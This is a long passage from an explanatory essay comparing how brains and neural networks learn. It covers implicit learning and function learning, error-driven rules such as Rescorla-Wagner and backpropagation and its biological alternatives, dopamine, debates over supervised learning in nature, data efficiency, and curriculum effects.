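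The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. In *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, their reply to Reber and another critic, Perruchet and Pacteau accept that many mental processes are unconscious. They deny only that people unconsciously work out abstract rules. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) found that people's judgments of isolated parts of strings could account for how they sorted whole strings, but the rules they gave when asked to describe their knowledge could not. When people say they know something without knowing how, they usually mean that they can't explain it unprompted. They do know more than they can explain this way, but the gap is smaller than it would be if they used a complete grammar and could say nothing about it.

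### How people continue a trend

"Trend-finding" can also mean working out how one quantity changes with another and extending the line, as an analyst does with a chart. Psychologists call this function learning. In a typical experiment, a computer shows a bar whose length stands for one quantity, and the participant guesses the matching length of a second bar. The computer then shows the right answer. After many trials, the participant makes guesses for new lengths without being shown the answers.

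In 1997, Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel trained people on values from the middle of a range, then tested them on higher and lower values. Participants continued the trend fairly accurately when it was a straight line, but less accurately when it was a curve, where their guesses stayed closer to a straight line than the true values did. Someone who had only memorised pairs of lengths would presumably have repeated the answer for the nearest familiar case, so her guesses would have levelled off at the edge of the training range.

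Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky made this preference much easier to see in 2007. They arranged learners in chains of nine. The first person in each chain learned from examples that followed a rising line, a falling line or a U-shaped curve, or had no pattern. That person's answers on the test then became the next person's training examples, and so on down the chain. Most chains ended with a rising straight line, often after only a few people, whatever the first person had seen. Some chains that began with a falling line kept it.

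The reason is easiest to see with an idealised learner who follows Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible relationships before seeing any examples. The probability of a relationship h, given the examples d, is then proportional to two numbers multiplied together:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the prior, and P(d | h) is how likely the examples would be if h were true. Suppose that each learner picks a relationship at random according to these probabilities and passes on examples of it. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in a long enough chain, each relationship turns up with its prior probability, whatever the original examples were. If people learn roughly this way, the rising line at the end of the chain comes from what they expected before they saw any examples.

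Real learners may not choose in this way, and a chain exaggerates small biases because each person adds to the last one's errors. Still, the result suggests that when examples leave room for doubt, people fill the gaps with the relationship they already expect, usually "more of this goes with more of that". A person who sees a clear U won't necessarily report a straight line.

### Patterns in random events

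People also find patterns where there are none. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, for instance that a fair coin is "due" to come up tails after five heads, when the chance is still one half. Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook found the same mistake in records of the Maryland state lottery. Bets on a number fell sharply just after it won and took months to recover, although it was as likely to win as before.

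Perruchet used the gambler's fallacy in 1985 to separate what people expect from what they have learned by association. His participants heard a tone, followed on a random half of the trials by a puff of air to the eye, and rated how strongly they expected the puff. After several trials in a row with a puff, they expected another one less, as the fallacy predicts. But they blinked more at the tone, as if a puff had become more likely. *Dissociating the effects of automatic activation and explicit expectancy on reaction times* describes a later version in which people pressed a key when a signal followed the tone. After a run of trials with the signal, they pressed faster even though they expected it less.

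Both reactions were mistaken, because the chance never changed, but they went in opposite directions. The blinking fits a gradual strengthening of associations, which associationists consider central to all learning. The conscious expectation looks more like a theory about how chance ought to behave. Critics have suggested that the key presses became faster only because people respond faster to a signal they have just seen several times, whatever they have learned about the tone. If the original explanation is right, one person can draw two conflicting conclusions from the same sequence of events.

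### What "pattern-finding machine" leaves out

The experiments described so far mostly tested what people absorb from examples, but people can also invent a rule and test it. In the 1950s, Jerome Bruner and his colleagues laid out 81 cards that differed in the shape, number and colour of their figures and in the number of borders. Participants had to discover which cards belonged to a hidden category by pointing to one card at a time and hearing whether it belonged. Some used a strategy Bruner called conservative focusing, in which they started from a card that belonged and then chose cards that differed from it in one feature. If the new card still belonged, that feature didn't matter. A person who learns the category this way can usually say what it is, so people can sometimes explain what they have learned from examples.

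Bennett and Gobet describe how psychologists later moved away from explaining category learning by rules. Everyday categories such as "furniture" have no feature that every member shares, so researchers proposed that people compare a new object with a typical member of the category or with remembered examples. But people still look for rules when they are prompted to. In 1961, Roger Shepard and his colleagues taught people to sort eight figures that differed in shape, colour and size. One category contained black triangles and white squares, large or small. People learned it faster than a category whose members looked similar overall, though the similar-looking category should have been easier if people were only comparing appearances. Kenneth Kurtz and his colleagues found in 2013 that this advantage depended largely on instructions telling people to look for a rule.

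Looking for a rule doesn't always help. In Perruchet and Pacteau's first experiment, students who were trying to find the rules sorted strings no better than those who were not.

People also learn by instruction. Someone who is told that V never follows V can reject MTVV without having seen any legal strings. A teacher can also correct what a child has inferred from experience, for example by explaining that whales are mammals although they look like fish. Children rely less on instruction when learning a first language because, as Aslin and Saffran note, parents rarely correct their children's grammar.

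People also learn by explaining things. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) reviews cases in which people gain new knowledge without new observations. Students who explain material to themselves learn it better, particularly when they later face problems that go beyond it. In experiments on learning new categories, people asked to explain were more likely to discover broad patterns in the examples. Language models can benefit similarly from writing out intermediate steps before they answer, so this kind of learning separates people from machines less clearly than it once did.

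Causal judgments can also require people to think about something they have never observed. In one experiment that Lombrozo describes, viewers watched one ball knock another into a target. Their eye movements suggested that they also followed the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. They judged that the first ball had caused the hit because the second ball would have missed on that imagined path.

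## How errors change connections in networks and in brains

Perruchet's participants blinked at a tone because a puff of air sometimes followed it. This is conditioning, the kind of learning Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. The comparison between brains and networks works best for conditioning, because psychologists describe it with almost the same equation that engineers use for learning in networks.

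### The same rule for animals and networks

The rule that Rescorla and Wagner proposed in 1972 gives the change in one association after one trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a signal, such as a tone, and an outcome, such as food. ΣV is the sum of V for every signal present on that trial, which represents how strongly the animal expects the food. λ is the value ΣV would have if the expectation matched the outcome. α and β are constants that depend, respectively, on how noticeable the signal is and how strongly the outcome drives learning. The part in brackets is the error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

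For a network with one layer of learning connections, engineers use the delta rule:

Δw = η(t − y)x

Here w is a connection weight, x is the input to that connection, y is the network's output and t is the target, the output it should have produced. The learning rate η sets the size of each step.

Suppose a tone is the only signal and food always follows it. Let αβ be 0.2, let λ be 1 and let V start at 0. On the first trial the error is 1, so V rises to 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8, so V rises by 0.16, to 0.36. The third trial raises it to 0.488. In a network with an input of 1, a target of 1, a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting weight of 0, the weight takes exactly the same values. Rescorla himself called the delta rule "virtually identical" to the Rescorla-Wagner model in a 1988 passage that Rothschild quotes.

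Both rules predict an effect called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin reported in the late 1960s. Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock. He then gave them the same shock after the noise and a light together. When he tested the light alone, these rats showed hardly any fear of it, though rats trained only with the noise and light together feared it strongly.

By the end of the first stage, V for the noise is close to 1. When the light is added, ΣV is already close to 1, so the error is close to zero and the light gains almost no strength. Under a rule like Hebb's, which strengthens connections between things that occur together, the light would have gained strength. Kamin also found that rats learned about the light if he made the shock stronger when he introduced it. This fits the error rule, because a stronger shock raises λ and creates a new error.

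The rules also predict that associations can weaken even when food still arrives every time. If a tone and a light are trained separately until each has a V of 1, and are then presented together with the usual portion of food, the sum is 2 and the error is −1. With a step size of 0.2, each association falls to 0.8. Animals do lose some of their expectation in experiments like this.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain why an animal that has heard a tone many times with no consequence is slower to learn that the tone predicts food. Those early trials involved no error, so under the rule they should have changed nothing. Blocking may also be less reliable than textbooks suggest. In 2016, Elisa Maes and her colleagues reported 15 failures to reproduce it in rodents. Psychologists infer V from behaviour rather than measuring it in the brain, so the shared equation is not evidence about what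 any particular synapse does.

### One step of backpropagation

The delta rule is enough for a single layer, because each weight there acts on the output directly. In a deeper network, an early weight affects the output only through later ones. The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

h = w1 × x

y = w2 × h

Let x be 1, w1 be 0.5 and w2 be 2. The hidden unit's activity h is then 0.5 and the output is 1. If the target is 2, the error is 1, and the loss, ½(t − y)², is 0.5. Let the learning rate be 0.1.

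The second weight is easy to correct, because the delta rule still applies, with the hidden activity as the input:

Δw2 = η(t − y)h = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05

To correct the first weight, one has to know how much it affects the output. Raising w1 by 0.01 raises the hidden activity by 0.01, and w2 then doubles this, so the output rises by 0.02. Backpropagation takes account of the doubling by multiplying the error by w2:

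Δw1 = η(t − y) × w2 × x = 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2

So w1 becomes 0.7 and w2 becomes 2.05. The new output is 0.7 × 2.05, or 1.435, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.16.

The change to w1 depended on the value of w2. If w2 had been negative, raising w1 would have lowered the output, so the correction would have needed the opposite sign. In a large network, a hidden unit may feed thousands of others, and backpropagation needs all of the unit's outgoing weights to correct its incoming ones.

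### Why this is hard for a synapse

A computer program can look up w2 in memory, but a synapse has access only to what reaches it, such as the activity of the two cells it joins and the chemicals around it. The credit assignment problem is how to find which connections were responsible for an error, so that the right ones change. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* compares synapses to ants that do their own tasks without knowing the colony's goals.

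*Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) traces the best-known objection to backpropagation in the brain back to Francis Crick. In 1989 he pointed out that backpropagation, taken literally, seems to require information to travel quickly backwards along the axon, the fibre that carries a cell's output, from every synapse at its far end. Substances do travel backwards along axons, but far too slowly for this.

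The brain could instead send errors back through separate return fibres. But for backpropagation to work, each return connection would need the same strength as the forward one, and the two would have to stay equal as the brain learned. Brain areas often have connections running in both directions, but neuroscientists don't think their strengths match this precisely. Stephen Grossberg, who studies mathematical models of the brain, called the need for matching strengths the weight transport problem.

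One way to avoid the problem is to send every synapse the same signal, which indicates only whether the result was good or bad. A synapse could then strengthen if its activity tended to coincide with good results. This works, but slowly, because the effect of any one cell is hard to detect when millions contribute to a result. In one of Lillicrap and colleagues' simulations, a rule of this kind learned much more slowly than backpropagation. Theorists have therefore looked for signals that differ from cell to cell.

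### Return connections with random strengths

Lillicrap and colleagues tested a simple solution called feedback alignment, which replaces w2 in the correction for w1 with a fixed random number B. Correcting the synapse no longer requires information about the connections ahead of it.

If B is 1 in the two-weight network, w1 rises to 0.6 instead of 0.7, and the output reaches 1.23. The output moves in the right direction, but more slowly than with backpropagation. If B is −1, the first correction moves the output the wrong way, to 0.82, because w1 falls to 0.4.

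The network can recover even from this if training continues. Soon w1 becomes negative, and the ordinary delta rule, which still governs w2, then pushes w2 down until it is negative too. B now has the right sign, because lowering w1 raises the output. The output falls as low as about −1.9 along the way, but after 14 steps it is 1.91 and approaching the target of 2. The return connection B stayed fixed throughout, while the forward connection w2 changed to match its sign.

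In larger networks, many of the random return weights have roughly the right effect from the start. Lillicrap and colleagues measured the angle between their method's correction signal and backpropagation's. It began near 90 degrees, where the signal is useless, and soon shrank, though never to zero. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, the new method misclassified 2.1% of the images and backpropagation 2.4%, averaged over 20 runs. When the researchers randomly removed half of the connections in both directions, the new method's error was 2.4%.

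These simulations disprove the claim that learning with several layers requires exact return connections, but they do not show that brains use random ones. The paper also leaves open how the brain would compute and represent the error. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that the method works well in shallow networks but gets worse as layers are added. Other researchers have reduced this problem in some networks by rescaling the output of each layer.

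### Changing the activity before the weights

In the theory of predictive coding, each level of the brain predicts the activity of another level, and some cells signal the mismatch between predicted and actual activity. When a predictive coding network learns, its activity first settles into a pattern that keeps the mismatches small overall, and then its weights change.

In the two-weight network, w1 predicts a hidden activity of 0.5, but an output of 2 would need a hidden activity of 1. The compromise that minimises the sum of the squared mismatches is 0.9. The hidden unit is then 0.4 above its prediction, and the output, which would be 1.8, is 0.2 short of the target. Each weight now changes by the learning rate times the mismatch at its own end times the activity feeding it:

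Δw1 = 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04

Δw2 = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018

Neither calculation mentions the other weight. The output rises only to about 1.09, but the synapse has all the information it needs.

The mismatch at the hidden unit, 0.4, is w2 times the mismatch at the output, 0.2, just as backpropagation multiplies errors by w2. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this holds generally. Once the activity has settled, errors in predictive coding have the same structure as in backpropagation, although the weight changes usually differ in size. Because of this likeness, predictive coding still has the weight transport problem. The hidden activity settled at 0.9 because the output mismatch pushed it upwards through a return connection of strength 2, the same strength as w2. Max and colleagues list this copying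 of weights among the biological weaknesses of the classic predictive coding model.

Their own model has separate cells for errors and for what those errors are about, and its wiring between areas is based on measurements from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. The two kinds of cell don't have to be paired exactly, and the model learns continuously rather than in alternating phases. In simulations, it approximates backpropagation across many areas.

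Many parts of the brain contain cells that respond to mismatches between what an animal expects and what it perceives. These cells have been found in several species, including humans, monkeys, mice and birds. Max and colleagues argue that if the cortex has cells that signal errors, and all its neurons can learn, then it should make the fullest use of those errors, which is what backpropagation does. This is a good reason to look for something like backpropagation in the brain. But a cell that responds to surprises might only help to direct attention, so its existence doesn't prove that its signal reaches the right synapses and changes them.

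Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) think researchers have been too keen to make predictive coding imitate backpropagation. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, they argue that a network learns better when its activity settles before its connections change, a process they call "prospective configuration".

In one example, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led to the wrong expectation, including one that the sound and the smell share, so the bear also expects a weaker smell of salmon next time. With prospective configuration, the shared activity falls first, which makes the expected smell weaker than the actual smell. Learning then strengthens the connection to the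 smell to correct the difference.

Suppose the sight of the river feeds one hidden unit, which feeds "sound" and "smell", and that every weight is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of backpropagation lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.81 and the expected smell from 1 to 0.9. One step of prospective configuration lowers the sound to about 0.92 and the smell to about 0.99. Prospective configuration learns less from a single step, but the unwanted drop in expected smell is about a sixth of the drop in expected sound, compared with about half for backpropagation.

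Song and colleagues found the same advantage in larger simulations. As networks gained layers, backpropagation moved their outputs less directly towards the target, while prospective configuration kept them much closer to a straight path. Prospective configuration also learned an image task faster in a 15-layer network. The researchers focused on conditions that animals face, such as learning from each experience as it comes. Engineers usually average the corrections from many examples, which makes backpropagation steadier.

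As evidence about the brain, Song and colleagues report that their model reproduces results from experiments on movement, fear and reward in people and rats, and that backpropagation does not. They also point out that when an animal receives juice it was expecting, activity changes quickly in several areas of its cortex. But under most theories, an event as important as juice would change brain activity. To confirm their theory, experimenters would have to show that the activity settles into the pattern the animal will produce after learning, and that the synapses then change to preserve it.

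### Recordings from dendrites

Other proposals put the comparison inside a single cell. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, receive input on branches called dendrites. Their basal dendrites spread near the cell body, while a longer apical dendrite reaches towards the surface of the brain. *Local processors*, a 2026 article on dendrites and AI, describes a scheme in which the apical dendrite receives a teaching signal from higher areas and the basal dendrites receive ordinary input. The mismatch between the two serves as the cell's local error.

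This idea has several versions. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025), the error is the difference between excitation from higher areas and inhibition from neighbouring cells. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (2026) uses a circuit in which neighbouring cells learn to imitate the activity of the layer above. Because real cells combine inputs from many sources, Max and colleagues doubt that they could copy other cells exactly, as some of these models require. In their simulations, two leading models of this type also failed to scale beyond two brain areas.

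Recent recordings from mice have begun to test such ideas. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual synapses in the motor cortex while mice learned a movement. Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours, while those on the basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell itself fired. When the researchers stopped the cells from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less, but the apical ones were unaffected.

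The experiment shows that one cell can follow two learning rules at once, whereas a typical artificial network uses one rule throughout. But both rules depend on which things were active together, and neither uses an error signal, so they don't explain how a synapse changes in a way that improves the movement. It therefore seems too strong to say, as Komiyama does in a quote from UC San Diego, that the discovery fundamentally changes the understanding of how the brain solves credit assignment.

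An MIT news article of March 2026 describes a more direct test by Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and their colleagues. In an ordinary task, researchers don't know whether a particular neuron should become more or less active, so they can't tell whether it is receiving the right correction. The team avoided this problem by connecting eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a computer. To earn a sugary reward, the mouse had to raise the activity of some of these neurons and lower that of the others. A visual display showed the mouse how it was doing. The mice learned to do this within a week.

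Meanwhile, the researchers watched the neurons' dendrites through a microscope. The two groups of neurons received opposite signals there, matching the opposite changes they needed to make. When the team suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that signals tailored to particular neurons instruct learning in the cortex.

This is the best evidence so far that the brain does more than send every neuron the same signal about success or failure, and suppressing the signals makes it unlikely that they were merely a by-product of learning. But the experiment doesn't show how the brain determines which signal to send each neuron. The computer also connected these neurons directly to the result, so they resemble the last layer of a network more than a hidden one. The task didn't require assigning credit through many layers, which is what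 makes backpropagation remarkable. Harnett says it is still unknown how closely the brain's method resembles backpropagation.

Some learning in the brain doesn't proceed by small steps like those of gradient descent. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, that strengthen after a single long-lasting electrical event in the dendrites. The input to the synapse can arrive seconds before or after that event. This strengthening can happen when an animal explores a new place.

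### Where the error comes from

Learning methods that use errors need something to compare the output with. For the cat network, people supplied the right answers as labels. Parents sometimes name animals for a child, but not thousands of times.

The next observation can also provide the correct answer, as the next word of a text does for a chatbot in training. Someone who reaches for a cup and misses it gets a correction to their prediction without a teacher. Lillicrap and colleagues consider such mismatches between expected and actual perceptions a key part of explaining where a brain could get its errors.

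A third source is reward, which is harder to use. At the end of a chess game, a player learns that she won but not which of her 40 moves deserve the credit. Sutton and Barto's method for this, temporal-difference learning, updates a prediction of the reward still to come at every step. In its simplest form, the error is:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward received at this step, V(now) is the prediction before the step and V(next) is the prediction after it. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, and one move later at 0.7, the error is 0.2, so the program raises its estimate for the earlier position.

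### Dopamine and reward

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to communicate. In the 1990s the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys that were learning that a signal came before a drop of juice. At first the cells fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their activity dropped below its normal level at the moment the juice was due.

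Temporal-difference learning predicts all three results. Suppose the juice is worth 1. Before training, the monkey predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, an unexpected signal raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs at the signal. When the juice arrives, it is worth what the monkey predicted, so the error is 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1. Schultz published this interpretation in 1997 with Peter Dayan and Read Montague.

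Those recordings established a correlation. Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues used Kamin's blocking procedure to test whether dopamine causes learning. Their rats already knew that one signal predicted sugar, so they should have learned little about a second signal presented alongside it. In 2013 the team reported that rats learned more about the second signal if the researchers activated dopamine cells when the expected sugar arrived, artificially supplying the missing error.

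Neuroscientists still disagree about which learning rule dopamine follows. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine in mice better fits a rule in which an animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it. Even if the temporal-difference account is right, dopamine solves only part of the credit assignment problem. It reaches large groups of cells, and Harnett calls learning by such signals inefficient because all the synapses get basically the same one. In the two-weight network, this would be like adjusting w1 using the error of 1 but no information about w2.

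### Does supervised learning occur in nature?

Training on examples paired with correct answers is called supervised learning. Sutton's remark that squirrels don't go to school came from an argument about whether animals learn anything this way. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that children begin by imitating other people. Sutton disagreed, saying he sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes, though nobody gives them examples of either. A baby may want to make the same sound as its mother, but it has no example of the muscle movements that would produce it.

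According to Sutton, animals learn in two basic ways. They predict what will happen and find out whether they were right, and they try actions and learn from the consequences. Nothing tells the animal what it should have done in either case. He says language models differ because they learn from examples of what a person did in a given situation.

Patel's best counterexample came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could work them all out alone. Each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this, but called it a small addition to the prediction and trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

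In June 2026, Rothschild granted that nature does not supply animals with labelled examples, but denied that this settles the matter, because much of today's AI makes its own labels. A language model takes them from its text. An image generator learns to remove random noise that its training program added to pictures, so the right answer is known from the start. Temporal-difference learning uses a program's later predictions as targets for its earlier ones. Rothschild suggests that brains may do something similar by treating each new moment of experience as the label for the last prediction. He cites the dopamine findings as a parallel to Sutton's own temporal-difference learning.

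Rothschild anticipates the objection that this makes "supervised" mean almost nothing, since any learner needs some sign of whether it is improving. The important point for him is that a network can solve the new version of the problem, which is not always the case. He notes that deep networks still don't recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them, even with plenty of data.

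Much of the dispute between Sutton and Rothschild is over the term "supervised learning". Sutton already accepts that animals learn by comparing predictions with what happens, which is most of what Rothschild wants to call supervised learning in nature. Their substantive disagreement is about actions. An animal can eventually check a prediction against what happens, but a bad result doesn't show it which action would have been better. The dopamine evidence supports Rothschild on how animals learn to predict reward, but it doesn't show that they are also given a correct action to learn from.

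The cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps make movements accurate, comes closer to doing so. When a movement misses its target, climbing fibres send signals to cells that help control it, and these signals change the strength of other synapses on those cells. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* argues that the signals vary in strength rather than only marking whether an error occurred. Researchers still disagree about which combinations of signals strengthen or weaken a synapse. But if the theory is broadly right, Sutton's claim is too sweeping, because part of an animal's brain receives corrections for particular movements.

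Songbirds complicate the claim in another way. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until his own resembles it, so he does learn from an example of what to produce. But as with Sutton's babbling infant, the example is a sound and contains no instructions for the muscles. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues reported that when they played a noise over part of a finch's song to make it seem wrong, certain dopamine cells became less active. When they played no noise over a part they often disturbed, the same cells became more active. The finch seems to judge his attempts against the remembered song, and then to learn from whether each one was better or worse than expected.

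## How much experience each needs and how each generalises

Children learn to talk from far less language than a chatbot does. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) cites an estimate that a child hears several million words a year. At five million a year, a 20-year-old has heard about 100 million words.

Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The leading American companies mostly keep their totals secret, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the 20-year-old has heard.

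### Language models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what language models can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child receives. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a harder track. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organisers want to encourage more efficient training and to make models similar enough to people that experiments on the models tell us something about humans. The fourth round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

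A model evidently doesn't need trillions of words to learn a good deal of grammar. After the challenge's first round, the organisers reported that the best entries, trained on small amounts of text, had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The comparison used the challenge's own tests, many of which check whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence such as "the dogs bark" to an ungrammatical one such as "the dogs barks". Commercial models probably use much of their extra text to learn facts, programming and other things that no child knows.

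The budgets are more generous than they look. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that a model may go through its text ten times, with no limit on computation, so a model in the larger track can read a billion words in all. The text is also already divided into words, whereas babies have to work out where words begin and end. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first round was of a kind children plausibly encounter.

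The winning methods can also differ from how a child learns. In 2025 the organisers ranked entries separately for language skills and for similarity to people. The winner for language skills in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Such a model uses the words on both sides of a gap, whereas a listener has to follow a sentence in order.

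The 2026 tests of how closely models resemble people measure more than the final score. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes one that checks whether human readers slow down at the words a model predicts poorly. Another compares the order in which models and children learn words.

### Possible reasons for the gap

One common explanation is that children also see, hear and touch things all day, and if you count those raw signals as well as words, their experience looks much closer in size to a chatbot's. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on how brains and networks differ, argues, however, that most of this input is repetitive. Someone who sits in a room looking at a screen receives an enormous number of signals but very little new information. The essay adds that blind and deaf people often reason normally, which would be odd if the quantity of sensory input mattered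 so much.

Children can also choose what to learn about, and a learner who asks the right questions needs fewer examples. But the essay expresses doubt that children choose very well, since they will happily watch the same video hundreds of times. It offers another explanation, that brains train unusually large networks in unusually large steps, but calls this "unlikely".

The gap may also be smaller than it looks from the totals, because networks do fairly well when they get the same experience as a young animal or child. In one of the studies the essay cites, researchers raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only visible object was a single shape on a screen. They then trained networks on what a chick would have seen while moving around virtual copies of the chambers. Both the chicks and the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles.

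In another study, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six months and two years. The network learned to match many everyday words to pictures. It picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These tasks are narrow, and a two-year-old can do much more with a word than pick out a picture. But the results are evidence against the idea that networks always need vastly more examples than living things.

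### Whether evolution counts as training

Another explanation is that a baby's brain has already had hundreds of millions of years of training. Hasson and colleagues write that evolution can "pre-train" the connections of a brain. The retina, for example, has largely fixed wiring and processes images before the brain receives them. Many insect circuits also work from birth.

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge comes with this wiring. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Gary Marcus argue that children are born knowing some things about the world, for instance that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Hasson and colleagues think children need little inborn knowledge, because it would be inefficient for evolution to build in what a child can learn from experience.

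The size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. Human DNA has about three billion letters, and each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which leaves 0.00006 bits for each, even if the whole genome described only the brain. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used this kind of calculation to argue that genes must supply general rules for wiring a brain rather than the strengths of individual connections. A trained network, by contrast, stores the value of every weight.

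Evolution therefore seems more like designing a network than training one. Engineers also spent decades choosing network layouts and training methods by trial and error, and nobody counts that work in a chatbot's 36 trillion tokens. If we count evolution as part of a child's experience, we should also count the engineers' work as part of the chatbot's.

What we inherit still matters a great deal. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have heard plenty of speech without learning to talk. This doesn't show whether children inherit knowledge of grammar or just a brain that is better at learning it. In either case, evolution can help explain why a child needs fewer words than a language model, but it can't supply the missing words, because children don't inherit memories of English.

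### Rules before exceptions

People and networks can go through similar stages as they learn, even when they need different amounts of experience. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. There were eight different bugs, which varied in their wings, antennae and body pattern, with two versions of each. The wings (or, for some people, another feature) gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Participants saw 240 pictures and were told the right answer after each one.

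Most people noticed the simple rule first and applied it to the exceptions too. When rule-following bugs and exceptions were mixed from the start, people got 44% of the exceptions right in the first 48 trials, which is worse than guessing.

Some participants saw no exceptions at first and then more and more, until exceptions made up half of the last block. Others saw the reverse order. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of bugs. The table shows how many learners ended up following both the rule and its exceptions.

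| Order of examples | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, exceptions added gradually | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Steady mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Many exceptions first, then fewer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The networks resemble people partly because the researchers chose settings that made them do so. They tried various learning rates and amounts of random noise, and kept the combination that best reproduced the average human scores. They also fitted the share of trials on which a network guessed, which came out at 30%. So the close match between the human and network learning curves is weaker evidence than it looks. But starting with the rule helped networks with the exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations tried, so this result hardly depends on the fitting.

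Rubruck and colleagues explain the benefit by noting that a network learns to ignore features it doesn't yet need. While the wings are enough, its hidden units respond mainly to wings and hardly at all to the other features. This makes it hard for backpropagation to bring those features back into use. In the two-weight network used earlier to explain backpropagation, the correction to each weight was multiplied by the other weight, so if both are close to zero, neither changes much. A growing number of exceptions repeatedly pushes the network to start using the ignored features.

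If this is right, the order of examples should matter most to learners who have already got used to ignoring some features. The researchers tested this on 1,027 new participants, who first practised on different bugs. One group could sort the practice bugs by a single feature, while the other had to use a combination of two. Starting with the rule raised the share of people who mastered the main task from 41.7% to 78.8% after single-feature practice, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after practice with combinations.

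Networks showed the same difference. This is better evidence than the first experiment gave, because the researchers kept the earlier settings and refitted only the amount of guessing. The networks still gained less than people did from a good order. Unlike people, they also became slightly worse at the ordinary bugs, but this decline disappeared when all the networks finished with the same mixture of examples.

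### Learning one task after another

When a network trained on one task learns another, the new training can overwrite the old, a well-known problem called catastrophic interference. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) describes people as able to learn several tasks in succession with little interference, but as doing worse when the tasks are mixed together, whereas standard networks do better with the mixture.

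Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, found that the contrast depends on how similar the tasks are. Their 305 participants learned the summer and winter positions of six plants on a circular map of an imaginary planet. One rule linked the two positions. For example, every plant's winter position might be 120° clockwise from its summer position. Participants then learned six new plants and went back to the first six.

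The rule for the new plants stayed the same for some people and shifted for others, either by 30° (say, from 120° to 150°) or by 180°. With a 30° shift, the old rule helped people start learning the new plants, but many kept using the new rule when they returned to the first plants. A 180° shift made the new plants harder to learn, but people were less likely to misapply the new rule when they went back.

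Networks given the same sequence of plants behaved similarly. After the small shift they used the new rule for the old plants, and after the large one they went back to the old rule. The researchers looked inside the networks and found that, with the small shift, a network represented both sets of plants in the same pattern of hidden activity, so changing the rule for one set changed it for the other. With the large shift, it formed a separate pattern for the new set. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports interference in both brains and a network when two tasks have similar but not identical dimensions.

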